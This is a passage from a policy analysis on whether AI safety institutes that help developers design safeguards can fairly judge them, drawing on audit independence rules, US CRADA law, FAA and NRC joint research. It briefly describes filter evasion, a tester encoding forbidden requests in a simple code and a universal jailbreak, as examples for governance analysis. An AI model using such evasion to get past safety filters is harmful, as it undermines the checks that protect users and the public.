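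Other researchers studied going-concern opinions, which leave less room for other explanations. An auditor gives one when it doubts that a company can stay in business. Clients dislike these warnings because they frighten lenders, so an auditor who fears losing fees might withhold one. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) tested this on American companies in financial difficulty and found no significant link between other fees and the warnings. Quick and colleagues list 19 studies of going-concern opinions. Ten found no link, four found that auditors with higher other fees were less willing to give a warning, and five had mixed results.

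Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that restated their accounts with similar companies that did not. A restatement corrects accounts that the auditor had approved, so it is good evidence of a poor audit. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal auditing, two of the services Congress had just banned, had no significant link with restatements. Companies that bought tax advice from their auditor restated less often, which fits the idea of knowledge spillover. Companies that paid more for unspecified other services restated more often.

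Quick and colleagues reviewed 124 studies published between 1985 and 2022. Most found that fees for nonaudit services had no significant effect on audit quality. Studies that don't find an effect are harder to publish, so the full body of research may contain even less evidence of harm. Most British studies, however, linked higher nonaudit fees to worse audits. The reviewers conclude that the evidence on actual quality does not justify restricting these services. An earlier assessment of 40 years of research, *Are auditors compromised by nonaudit services?*, found "no smoking gun evidence" connecting them with audit failures.

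That conclusion needs some caution. Several American studies linked advisory work to worse audits before the 2002 reforms but found little or no effect afterwards. Since the reforms, auditors can no longer sell the services that Congress thought most dangerous, so a lack of harm in later data may mean that the bans worked. This caveat doesn't apply to Kinney and colleagues or to DeFond and colleagues, who found little or no harm in data from before the bans.

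The evidence on trust is less favourable to the auditors. Most studies reviewed by Quick and colleagues found that investors had less confidence in a company's audit when the auditor earned more from other work. For example, the company's share price reacted less to its reported profits. An audit that investors don't believe loses much of its purpose, even though they may be wrong about its quality. Quick and colleagues therefore accept bans on other work as a way to protect confidence, but would still allow tax advice.

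### What the studies can say about self-review

Almost all this research measures fees, which are a reasonable measure of how much an auditor stands to lose but a poor measure of whether it is checking its own work. An auditor could earn large fees for advice that has no effect on the accounts, or small fees for designing the system that produces them. So the reassuring results are mostly about a financial motive that the AI institutes do not have.

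A few studies in the review deal more closely with self-review, and their findings conflict. Gaver and Paterson (2014) examined insurers whose auditors also did actuarial work for them. They found signs of worse audits in the money these insurers set aside for future claims, which depends heavily on actuarial estimates. Prawitt and colleagues (2012) found a lower risk of misleading accounts when the outside auditor had also done internal audit work. The findings might differ because an estimate is a judgement that an auditor may want to defend, whereas internal auditing consists mostly of looking for problems. If so, the institutes should worry less about searching for flaws than about helping to decide what counts as safe enough.

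De Simone and colleagues (2015) found that American companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to report a serious weakness in their internal controls. The researchers traced this to companies fixing their controls in time, rather than to lenient auditors. Similarly, if an AI institute publishes fewer flaws in the products of a company it advises, the institute may have become too friendly with the company, or the company may have fixed the flaws before release. A count of published findings cannot show which happened, but a record of what testers found before each repair could.

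### An institute's tasks under audit rules

An institute's work with a developer ranges from ordinary testing to work that an auditor could not lawfully combine with an audit.

| Institute's task | Closest work in auditing | Position under audit rules | Main danger for the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Testing a client's accounts and controls | The auditor's normal job | Softening a finding to keep access |
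| Suggesting a repair | Recommending how to correct a weak control | Generally allowed if the client's managers make the decision | Preferring its own idea to a better one |
| Helping to design a safeguard | Designing financial systems or internal controls | EU rules ban both; US rules ban systems work that the audit will cover | Sharing responsibility for a failure |
| Judging that safeguard | Auditing one's own work | The firm is not independent | Missing or excusing its own mistakes |

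It is hard to draw the line between suggesting a safeguard and designing one. Suppose a tester gets past a filter by writing forbidden requests in a simple code. When she tells the developer, she is reporting a finding, and if she adds that the system should decode such messages before scoring them, she is making a suggestion. But if she then spends six weeks with the company's engineers, choosing which codes to cover and how suspicious a message must be before the filter blocks it, she has helped design the safeguard. When she later tests it, she will probably try the codes she already thought of. The system will pass, even though someone else might quickly break it with a code she never considered.

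By this standard, most of the documented red-teaming is unobjectionable. The institute usually reports a weakness, and the developer decides what to do about it. If the institute then retries the attack, it is checking the fix, as an auditor does when a client claims to have corrected an error. Anthropic itself decided to restructure its defences in response to a universal jailbreak, and its published account does not describe the institutes as designers of the new system.

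The advice the two institutes gave Anthropic on its monitoring plans and on evidence for its safety claims is harder to classify. Explaining what good evidence looks like resembles the actuarial help that the SEC allows. Telling the company which tests would be enough, and later accepting those tests as proof, would be much closer to self-review. The published accounts are too brief to show which the institutes did.

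Audit rules also require more than having different people do the judging. The American rules treat the entire firm as the "accountant", so an auditor cannot design a client's financial system in one office and audit it from another. The European ban extends to every member of an audit firm's international network. Applied literally, these rules would prevent the UK institute from judging any safeguard that one of its teams had helped to design. It would have to give the job to another body, much as it gave METR the transcripts of Mythos 5's attacks for a separate review.

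Britain has also tried separation within a firm. Quick and colleagues report that the British regulator told the four largest accounting firms to run their audit practices separately from their other businesses by June 2024, but the paper found no good evidence yet on whether this improves audits. Internal separation may be the only practical choice for a public body, though the small American centre might not have two groups with the right skills.

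An institute could copy some of the rules about staff more easily. It could bar staff hired from a developer from judging safeguards they worked on there, and change the leader of the team assigned to each developer every few years. EU law also requires an auditor who took no part in an audit to review its conclusions before publication. An institute could easily do the same, since the reviewer would need access to the files but not to the developer's model.

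### Where the comparison breaks down

The clearest difference from auditing is that the institute charges no fees, so copying the EU's 70 per cent fee cap would have no effect.

But an institute can depend on a company without taking its money. DeAngelo argued that an auditor typically loses money in its first year with a client and recovers it later, so the client can put pressure on it by threatening to leave. A red team also spends its first months learning how a developer's safeguards work, and that knowledge is useful only if the developer keeps giving it access. An auditor that loses one client usually has hundreds of others, whereas only a few companies make the most capable models. If access were counted as income, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably each provide more than 15 per cent of an institute's total, the share at which the EU begins to worry about an auditor's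 dependence on a client.

The institute also does not issue a formal opinion, whereas a listed company needs an audit report by law, and the auditor has to say whether the accounts follow published standards. Without a formal opinion, a lenient judgement can do less damage, but it is also harder to catch. When a company restates its accounts, everyone can see that the auditor approved wrong figures. If an institute calls a safeguard "substantially stronger" and someone breaks it a month later, the institute's description may still be correct.

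A ban on advice would do more harm in AI than it does in accounting. A company that cannot buy an accounting system from its auditor can buy one from dozens of other suppliers, but an AI developer has far fewer places to go for advice on its safeguards. If the testers who broke those safeguards could not suggest repairs, the flaws they found might take longer to fix. It makes more sense to let testers suggest repairs freely and to restrict who judges the repaired safeguards.

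Approval and disclosure would also need to work differently. An audit committee can approve an auditor's other work because its members represent the shareholders who rely on the audit. Nobody has that role when the UK institute decides to advise a developer. A senior official outside the testing teams could approve design work in advance and record who did it. Instead of fees, the institute could publish how many staff days it spent testing each developer's safeguards and how many it spent advising that developer. Readers of a system card would then know whether the institute had helped build a safeguard it tested, without learning anything useful for an attack.

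## What US federal laboratories' research agreements with companies show

Unlike audit law, which limits how far auditors may help the companies they examine, the law on US federal laboratories encourages government scientists to work with companies. Since 1986 it has done so through contracts called cooperative research and development agreements, or CRADAs. Mowery's *Using Cooperative Research and Development Agreements as S&T Indicators* traces CRADAs to the "industrial competitiveness crisis" of the 1980s, when Americans feared that their manufacturers were falling behind foreign rivals. Congress hoped companies would turn more of the laboratories' science into products.

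The US centre is part of NIST, whose laboratories can sign CRADAs, so it could use these agreements for its work with AI developers. A CRADA would settle some questions that the British memoranda leave open, such as who owns a joint invention.

### What each side gives and gets

Under 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property to a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The company can contribute all of these and money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The law gives no reason for this, though it does distinguish CRADAs from procurement contracts and federal funding awards. If a laboratory could pay its partner, it could use a CRADA to avoid the rules on both.

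The laboratory may use the company's money to hire people for the project, and they do not count towards the agency's staffing limit. This is convenient for ordinary research, but in a body that also tests the company's products, it would create jobs that depend on the company's continued funding.

A company keeps any invention that its own employees make without the laboratory's staff. In return, the government normally gets a permanent, free licence to use the invention for its own purposes. If a laboratory employee helps to make an invention, the laboratory can license it or transfer its ownership to the company. It must at least offer the company an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance.

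Suppose a NIST scientist and a developer's engineer invent and patent a filter that recognises forbidden requests written in code. If the agreed field is chatbots, the developer can take an exclusive licence and stop its rivals from using the filter in theirs. Government agencies can still use it free of charge. The government can also make the developer license the filter to a rival, but only in exceptional circumstances, such as a health or safety need that the developer is not reasonably meeting. The developer can challenge that decision in court. Until the case was decided, users of rival chatbots would go without a safeguard that a government scientist helped invent.

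Red-teamers mostly produce information rather than patentable inventions, so secrecy rules would matter more to them. The laboratory must never disclose trade secrets or confidential business information it gets from the company. It can also withhold the project's own results for up to five years, including from freedom of information requests, if they would have counted as confidential business information had they come from a company. A 2021 change to the law allows up to 30 years for some technologies, including nuclear ones.

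A detailed report on how to break a developer's filters might well qualify for five years of protection from disclosure. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so the public could see the report only after the product it describes has gone out of use. The protection is optional, however. The law doesn't guarantee the laboratory a right to publish or give the company a veto, so the two sides have to settle publication in the agreement.

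Agencies that use CRADAs must review their rules on employees' conflicts of interest. The law's main example is a current or former employee, or that person's partner, who negotiates an agreement or a licence with the government. If an agency cannot resolve such conflicts under existing law, it must propose changes to Congress. These provisions cover private gain but not the conflict that arises when a laboratory works with a company and later has to judge its product, probably because most laboratories never have to judge a partner company's product.

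The law also requires laboratory directors to give special consideration to small firms and to prefer businesses in the United States that agree to manufacture there. For a foreign-controlled company, directors must consider whether its home country lets American organisations make similar agreements. The agency must keep a record of every CRADA. Its head can reserve 30 days to reject an agreement or demand changes, and must explain either decision to the laboratory in writing.

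### Taxol, from proposal to licence

The cancer drug Taxol shows how these rules can work in practice. Scientists funded by the National Cancer Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), isolated its active ingredient from the bark of the Pacific yew and described it in 1971. By the late 1980s the drug looked promising, but the government could not produce enough of it and had no way to sell it. In 1989 the cancer institute publicly invited companies to propose a collaboration. Four applied, and the institute chose Bristol-Myers Squibb.

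The two sides signed a CRADA in January 1991. The company supplied the drug, Taxol, and the institute ran trials and gave the company exclusive use of the results. Scientists had described the active ingredient too long before for anyone to patent it, so the trial data were the most valuable thing the government had to offer. The FDA approved Taxol for ovarian cancer in December 1992. In 1996 the company licensed three inventions that NIH had made during the collaboration.

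The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the agreement in 2003. It reported that the company's supplies had allowed NIH to expand its trials from 500 patients to almost 29,000. NIH estimated that it had spent $183 million on Taxol-related research by the time the agreement ended in 1997. The company sold $9 billion worth of the drug between 1993 and 2002 and paid NIH $35 million in royalties, at a rate of 0.5 per cent of sales. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, spent $687 million on Taxol in six years.

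Patients probably got an effective drug sooner than they would have otherwise, so the CRADA did what Congress intended. It is much more doubtful that taxpayers got a fair price. The agreement included a reasonable-pricing clause, but NIH stopped asking for such clauses in 1995 because it thought they drove companies away. An AI institute that depends on voluntary access has a similar problem, since any condition it adds for the public's benefit gives a developer another reason to refuse.

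The cancer institute worked with the company to develop Taxol, while a separate agency, the FDA, decided whether the drug was safe and effective enough to sell. Both agencies belonged to the same department, but the FDA had its own reviewers and could legally keep Taxol off the market.

### Evidence that companies benefit

The best-known statistical study of CRADAs is *The Influence of Federal Laboratory R&D on Industrial Research* (Adams, Chiang and Jensen, 2003). It covers 220 industrial laboratories owned by 115 companies that make chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment and motor vehicles. The study compared several ways in which federal laboratories might influence companies, and measured CRADAs by how important research managers considered them. It found that CRADAs were the main channel through which federal laboratories increased companies' patenting and research spending.

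In the working paper that preceded the study, Adams and colleagues suggest that the agreements may work well because both sides have to put in effort and share the costs. This fits safeguard red-teaming, where testers learned most when the developer's engineers worked with them every week.

The finding is also relevant to whether free government testing replaces testing that companies would have paid for. If CRADAs had only saved companies money, their own research spending should have fallen, but it was higher. The same may not hold for safeguards. Companies have good reason to spend more when a federal laboratory's discovery gives them something new to develop and sell, but a repaired filter offers no comparable opportunity.

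CRADAs also may not have caused the higher patenting and spending. Companies choose whether to sign one, and those with ambitious research plans may be more likely to do so, but they might have patented and spent more anyway. Managers may also rate CRADAs as important because a project went well, which would make the agreements look more effective than they are.

Another concern was that laboratories would start pursuing patents for their own sake. Jaffe and Lerner (1999), in *Privatizing R&D*, studied the national laboratories after the reforms of the 1980s, which included CRADAs. The laboratories gradually caught up with research universities in patents per dollar of research. As the number of patents grew, their quality, measured by citations from later patents, stayed the same or improved, unlike at universities, where it fell. Working with industry therefore does not seem to have lowered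 the standard of the laboratories' inventions, though citation counts don't measure whether their scientists became less willing to criticise a partner.

In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, Congress' auditor, concluded that the Energy Department could not tell how effectively its laboratories transferred technology because it had not set overall goals and lacked reliable data. The AI institutes' published figures on their help to developers have a similar gap.

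### The agreements behind the American AI work

NIST has used CRADAs for AI, but mostly with partners other than the developers it tests. The largest example is the consortium that the US AI Safety Institute launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members, including AI companies, universities and charities. Members were to help develop guidelines and methods for testing AI. They had to sign a CRADA, although NIST could offer a different agreement to organisations that legally could not.

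A consortium reduces the risk of favouring one company, because its rivals and academics also take part. But the government can still change the agenda. In March 2025 Wired reported that a revised agreement had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request that members prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

The centre signed another CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for working with confidential data. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the model, the test questions or the underlying data have to stay secret. OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without taking a copy. If this works well for AI models, the centre could test a developer's model without receiving it or revealing the test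 questions to the developer.

This use of a CRADA poses little conflict of interest, because OpenMined does not sell the models that the centre judges. Joint work on methods can help the centre test every developer without giving it a reason to be lenient with any of them.

The agreements with AI developers look different. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* describes the August 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. So the companies and the government intended from the start for the same body to test the models and advise on them. NIST announced no terms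 on who would own the results or who could publish them.

MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has since renegotiated these agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, they cover research, tests before and after release, and work in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies may take part. The agreements also support "voluntary product improvements". By that month the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

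NIST did not specify the legal form of the May agreements, or any terms for ownership or publication. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said the work under the company's agreement would include assessing safeguards and helping to reduce risks to national security and public safety, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

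Even the announcement was hard to find for a while. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reports that the Commerce Department removed it from its website within a week and did not immediately explain why. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models, but it had not released the text when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September.

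| Arrangement | Legal form | Ownership of inventions | Publication of results | Does the public body also test its partner's models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI consortium, 2024 | CRADA for most members | Covered by CRADA law | Left to the agreement | Yes, for some members |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024, later renegotiated | Memoranda of understanding | Not announced | Not announced | Yes |
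| OpenMined, March 2026 | CRADA | Covered by CRADA law | Not announced | No |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced | Yes |
| Anthropic's nuclear filter, 2025 | "Public-private partnership" | Not announced | Not announced | Yes |

A memorandum can be enough for useful work. The US centre found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI repaired them within a day, even though there were no public rules on inventions. Memoranda may suit testing better than CRADAs, since they are quick to change and need not promise a company exclusive rights. But outsiders know only what NIST chooses to announce about a memorandum, whereas they can learn at least the outline of a CRADA's terms from the law.

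### The nuclear filter

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter it had developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after American nuclear weapons. The NNSA had been testing Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since the previous year. This is the clearest American case of a government body helping to design a safeguard, and it does not involve the centre.

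The filter has to distinguish a student's question about reactors from a request for help with a bomb. Anthropic's staff lack the secret knowledge needed to tell the two apart, and the NNSA could not simply share it with them. For privacy reasons, the NNSA also could not read users' conversations. So its experts wrote a list of warning signs that they could share, and Anthropic turned the list into a filter. Anthropic then generated hundreds of artificial conversations, ran them through the filter and asked the NNSA to check the results. The filter caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic has since used it on real traffic to its Claude models.

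This is a strong example of why governments should sometimes help developers, because neither side could have built the filter alone. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, so the public's contribution could benefit more than one company.

The test is weaker evidence than the filter's score suggests, because the NNSA helped check a filter based on its own list. If the experts had forgotten a warning sign, the filter would miss it, and they might not notice that it was also absent from the test conversations. The conversations were also artificial, and a real attacker would try to disguise the request. A second team that had the same security clearance but had not seen the list could write its own dangerous questions and try to get them past the filter. This would take much less work than building the filter and would show whether the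 list was complete.

Anthropic describes the work as a public-private partnership without identifying the legal instrument. If it was a CRADA, the 30-year limit on secrecy could apply to some of the results. There may be good reasons for secrecy, since a full list of warning signs would also tell an attacker which words to avoid. But the public would then have to rely on the two organisations that made the filter to report how well it works.

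### Why a good partner may be a poor judge

Congress designed CRADAs to help industry, so more patents and higher company spending count as success. An AI institute that improved developers' products would succeed in the same way. Neither the patent studies nor the Taxol case shows that a laboratory can also judge its partner fairly, because the laboratories did not have to. When a judgement was needed, as with Taxol, another agency made it.

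Federal laboratories have helped companies for 40 years with the approval of Congress, and companies' gains are part of the purpose. This counts against the view that such help is improper for a public body. By American standards, a developer that saves money through free red-teaming is not abusing the system. The more reasonable complaint is that the public doesn't know what it gets in return. CRADA law at least reserves a free licence for the government and requires directors to consider small firms, while the announcements of the developer agreements include nothing similar.

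The US centre could adopt some of these rules without turning its memoranda into CRADAs. It could publish a list of its agreements with their main terms, and make any safeguard its staff help invent available to every developer. It would also need a rule like the one that bars auditors from judging their own work, which CRADA law lacks.

Protecting the centre's findings from its own government would be harder. In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. The ban may have been partial, because NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in the middle of that month. But the centre is of limited use to American customers if it can publish criticism of Chinese models more easily than of American ones.

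By November officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. Critics feared that the White House might alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and money. An agreement with a developer could not rule out such interference, because it binds the company and the centre but not the president. CRADA law requires an agency head who rejects a laboratory's agreement to explain why in writing. A similar duty for anyone who blocks the publication of test results would let Congress see whether officials were protecting secret information or a company's interests.

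## What joint safety research in aviation and nuclear power shows

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's power reactors, both research safety together with the industries they regulate. They also regularly judge the companies they work with, which most federal laboratories never have to do, so they are a closer match for the AI institutes than those laboratories are. Unlike the institutes, the FAA can ground an aircraft and the NRC can shut down a reactor.

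### Choosing safety measures with the airlines

In February 1997, after several deadly airline crashes, a White House commission called for an 80 per cent cut in the rate of fatal accidents within ten years. The FAA and the industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) that year to meet this goal. According to CAST slides from 2017, its members include Boeing, Airbus, the engine maker GE, airline associations and pilots' unions, with the FAA, NASA, the Defense Department and the air traffic controllers' union on the government side. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, attends only as an observer, so it does not help choose safety measures whose failure it may later have to explain.

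CAST divided the work between two kinds of team. *Safer Skies*, an article from ALPA, the largest pilots' union, calls them joint safety analysis teams and joint safety implementation teams. An analysis team studies one type of accident, such as a crew flying a sound aircraft into a hillside they cannot see. It reviews the investigators' reports, lists what went wrong at each stage and looks for changes that might have prevented the accident. An implementation team then works out which of those changes airlines, manufacturers and the FAA could realistically make. CAST's members choose the final measures by consensus and carry them out voluntarily.

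Consensus makes companies likely to do what they agreed to, but it also lets a reluctant member hold up an expensive measure. The measures are voluntary, so an airline can decline one. But according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST identified, and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

### The 83 per cent claim

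CAST reported that it had beaten its target. *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, a page on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, reports the team's claim that its measures cut the fatality rate of American commercial flights by 83 per cent by 2007. The FAA gives the same percentage for 1998 to 2008.

The FAA's *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) attributes the whole fall to CAST in one passage, but in another it also credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities". MITRE (2021), a non-profit that runs research centres for the government, says only that programmes like CAST "contributed".

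How much CAST contributed depends on how far the risk would have fallen without it. Suppose the risk was 100 in 1998 and 17 in 2008. If new aircraft and new rules alone would have reduced it to 50, CAST's measures removed about two-thirds of the remaining risk, but if they would have reduced it to 20, CAST added little. Nobody can observe American aviation without CAST, and the causes are also hard to separate in principle. For example, CAST's plan included a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground, but the FAA also made that system compulsory in 2000.

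Fatal airline accidents are so rare that the choice of dates also affects the result. In February 2009, just after the period covered by the FAA's claim, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo and killed 50 people. The UK institute's 40-fold figure for safeguards has much the same problem.

A smaller case gives better evidence than the national figure that the cooperation worked, because the link between finding, repair and result is much easier to follow. Pilots in Northern California began reporting more terrain warnings that seemed wrong or overcautious. False alarms are dangerous because crews learn to disregard them. Analysts pooled data from many airlines, found what was setting off the warnings and identified other places with the same problem. CAST then adopted two measures to reduce the false alarms, and pilots reported fewer of them. An AI institute could document its work on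 each weakness in the same way.

### Who holds the airlines' data

The analysts found the false alarms through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry started in 2007. Airlines contribute recordings from their aircraft and reports in which employees admit mistakes. By January 2013 the programme had data from more than nine million flights and 136,000 reports, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General.

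MITRE, not the FAA, holds the confidential data and signs an agreement with each participant. Airlines remove the names of crews and companies before they submit data. A board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every analysis. According to the ASIAS website, participants still own the data they submit, other participants cannot see it directly, and nobody may use it to punish anyone. An airline can compare its record with the industry average, but not with a named competitor.

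The FAA's *Protection of Voluntarily Submitted Information* (2001) also allows the agency to promise not to disclose safety information that companies volunteer. This promise does not by itself determine whether the FAA may act on the information. In practice, the FAA usually responds to honest mistakes with training or better procedures, and reserves penalties for recklessness, deliberate violations and refusal to cooperate. In 2017, a crew landed on a taxiway because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. The crew's report allowed others to fix the lights before another flight made the same mistake.

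Confidentiality kept the FAA's own inspectors from using the programme's data to oversee airlines in 2013. Auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 74 per cent of the 292 who knew of the programme thought national trends would improve their work. The FAA had promised to send them such trends by the end of 2010, then moved the date to the end of 2015. DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still lacked access to the trends, although by then the programme covered 41 airlines and 99 per cent of airline operations.

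An FAA official defended the secrecy in The Washington Times (2013), saying that airlines would not otherwise provide the information. He is probably right about the raw data, but airlines should worry much less about the release of national trends that name no airline. The case shows that a promise of confidentiality can end up keeping information from the officials who most need it, which is a risk for AI institutes too.

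The public may learn even less. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (August 2025) proposed indefinite protection for information given to the body that now oversees this work, except information about crime, falsification or reckless conduct. The protection would cover whether a company had adopted a recommended measure, so passengers could not find out which airlines had declined one. If the UK institute accepted similar terms for its voluntary best practices, it would lose its main way of pressuring a developer that ignored them.

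Collecting data also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) cites FAA data on two nearby helicopter routes. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters and aeroplanes came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times, and within 500 feet 348 times. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the routes and available data among the causes. It also names the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor and recommends a public database of close encounters.

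A neutral organization that holds confidential data could also work for AI, since developers are reluctant to show competitors their weaknesses. But removing names would protect developers less than it protects airlines, because dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft, while only a few companies make the most capable models and their safeguards differ. A detailed account of a failure would often reveal which company it came from.

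### Boeing and the 737 MAX

While the FAA was working with Boeing in CAST, it also authorised some Boeing employees to decide, on its behalf, whether parts of a design met its rules. The agency delegates this work to company employees because it does not have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner. From 2009 Boeing selected and managed these representatives itself. They had to serve the FAA's interests while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

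The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in both crashes a false reading set it off repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had also made the software more powerful during development, and an international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how it worked.

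*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, attributes the aircraft's two crashes to Boeing's technical assumptions, its lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it calls a result of regulatory capture. Earlier that year, the committee had described inherent conflicts of interest among authorized representatives, the Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

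Delegation was one of several causes. Boeing was rushing to compete with Airbus and misjudged how fast pilots would react. A fully independent FAA team might have accepted the same mistaken assumptions, but an engineer whose manager wants the aircraft finished on time has less incentive to question them.

Joint research through CAST is different from the delegated approval involved in the MAX, so the MAX is not evidence against it. CAST picks measures that go beyond the FAA's rules, and its members' agreement doesn't make an aircraft legal to fly. But a representative's finding counts towards the approval itself. Separate federal regulations also apply, with Part 183 covering delegation and Part 193 covering the protection of shared safety information.

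The two can still affect each other. Officials who spend years solving problems with a company may start to trust it too readily when they have to approve its products. The House investigators complained of a history of FAA bias in Boeing's favour, but they did not trace it to CAST. CAST's good results also do not show that the FAA did its certification work well. Both crashes involved foreign airlines abroad, so the American fatality figures that the FAA quotes do not include their 346 deaths.

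Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual representatives, and a company can face penalties if its managers put improper pressure on them.

Boeing needed the FAA's approval for its aircraft, but AI developers decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, so AI institutes have no approval to delegate. The lesson would become important if governments began to require approval. They would be short of experts, as the FAA was, and would be tempted to let developers' employees certify the safeguards. An institute that had helped design those safeguards would be a better choice than the developer, but it would still be reviewing its own work.

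### Why Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 US law made a single agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, responsible for both encouraging a private nuclear industry and making sure it was safe. This seemed sensible at first, because the government had nearly all the experts and there was hardly any industry to regulate.

The arrangement lost public trust over the emergency cooling systems meant to flood a reactor's core if it loses its normal water supply. Around 1970, small experiments in Idaho suggested that the emergency water might escape before it reached the core. The commission issued interim rules in 1971 and opened hearings on them the next year. Scientists from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough.

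The dispute was partly about money. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the safety research budget, and its director cared most about a future type of reactor. The regulatory staff could not get all the studies they wanted on the reactors that companies were already building, because those studies had to compete for money with the agency's favourite project. Funding decisions could therefore prevent a finding without anyone having to suppress it.

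Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency, later absorbed into the Energy Department, took over research and development. Congress gave the NRC its own research office so it would not have to rely on the industry or on agencies promoting nuclear power for evidence. Also in 1974, Congress voted to make the National Transportation Safety Board fully independent of the Transportation Department, because its investigators might have to criticise the department's conduct.

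The UK institute's position is less extreme than the old commission's, since it neither licenses nor builds AI. But it has always belonged to a department that also promotes AI, and ministers decide how much money each part of the department gets. The research office is a more useful model than the split, because an institute needs a budget for studying awkward questions, and colleagues focused on growth must not be able to redirect that money.

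### Sharing research without sharing the decision

The NRC continued to work with industry after the split. Its research office has a memorandum of understanding with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that electricity companies fund. Addenda to the memorandum cover particular subjects, such as fire.

Under these arrangements, the NRC and EPRI can share data, technical information and the cost of experiments. This avoids paying twice for tests that may require burning full-size electrical equipment. Each side has to decide independently what the results mean for its own work. EPRI can advise its members on how to use a result, but only the NRC can decide whether it satisfies the law. Within the NRC, the licensing staff decides on a plant's application, not the research office.

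The two sides' best-known joint product concerns fire. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama accidentally set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire burned for about seven hours and disabled many of the plant's safety systems. The NRC responded with detailed rules, including how far apart cables must be. Many older plants struggled to comply, so in 2004 the agency let companies choose an alternative based partly on each plant's calculated fire risk.

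Companies needed a method for doing the calculation. The NRC's research office and EPRI published one in 2005 under the title NUREG/CR-6850. EPRI contributed its records of past fires, power companies provided plants for trial runs, and experts working for the two sides wrote the method together. In simplified form, it estimates how often a fire will lead to damage to the reactor's core:

core damage frequency = Σ λ × S × N × C

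For each possible fire, λ is how many times a year it starts, S is the chance that it is severe, N is the chance that nobody puts it out in time, and C is the chance that the resulting damage leads to core damage. Suppose fires start in a certain electrical cabinet once in 1,000 years. If S is 0.1, N is 0.2 and C is 0.01, fires in that cabinet would cause core damage 0.0000002 times a year, or once in five million years. The plant's total is the sum over all its possible fires.

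For the report, the two sides had to agree on how to use the data as well as share it, so they set up a procedure that let each side keep its own position if they could not reach consensus. They reached consensus on everything in the report. The report also stated that the NRC's participation did not imply approval of any application based on the method. Companies then submitted their own calculations, and the licensing staff questioned them. Shearon Harris and Oconee were the first two plants to win approval, both in 2010.

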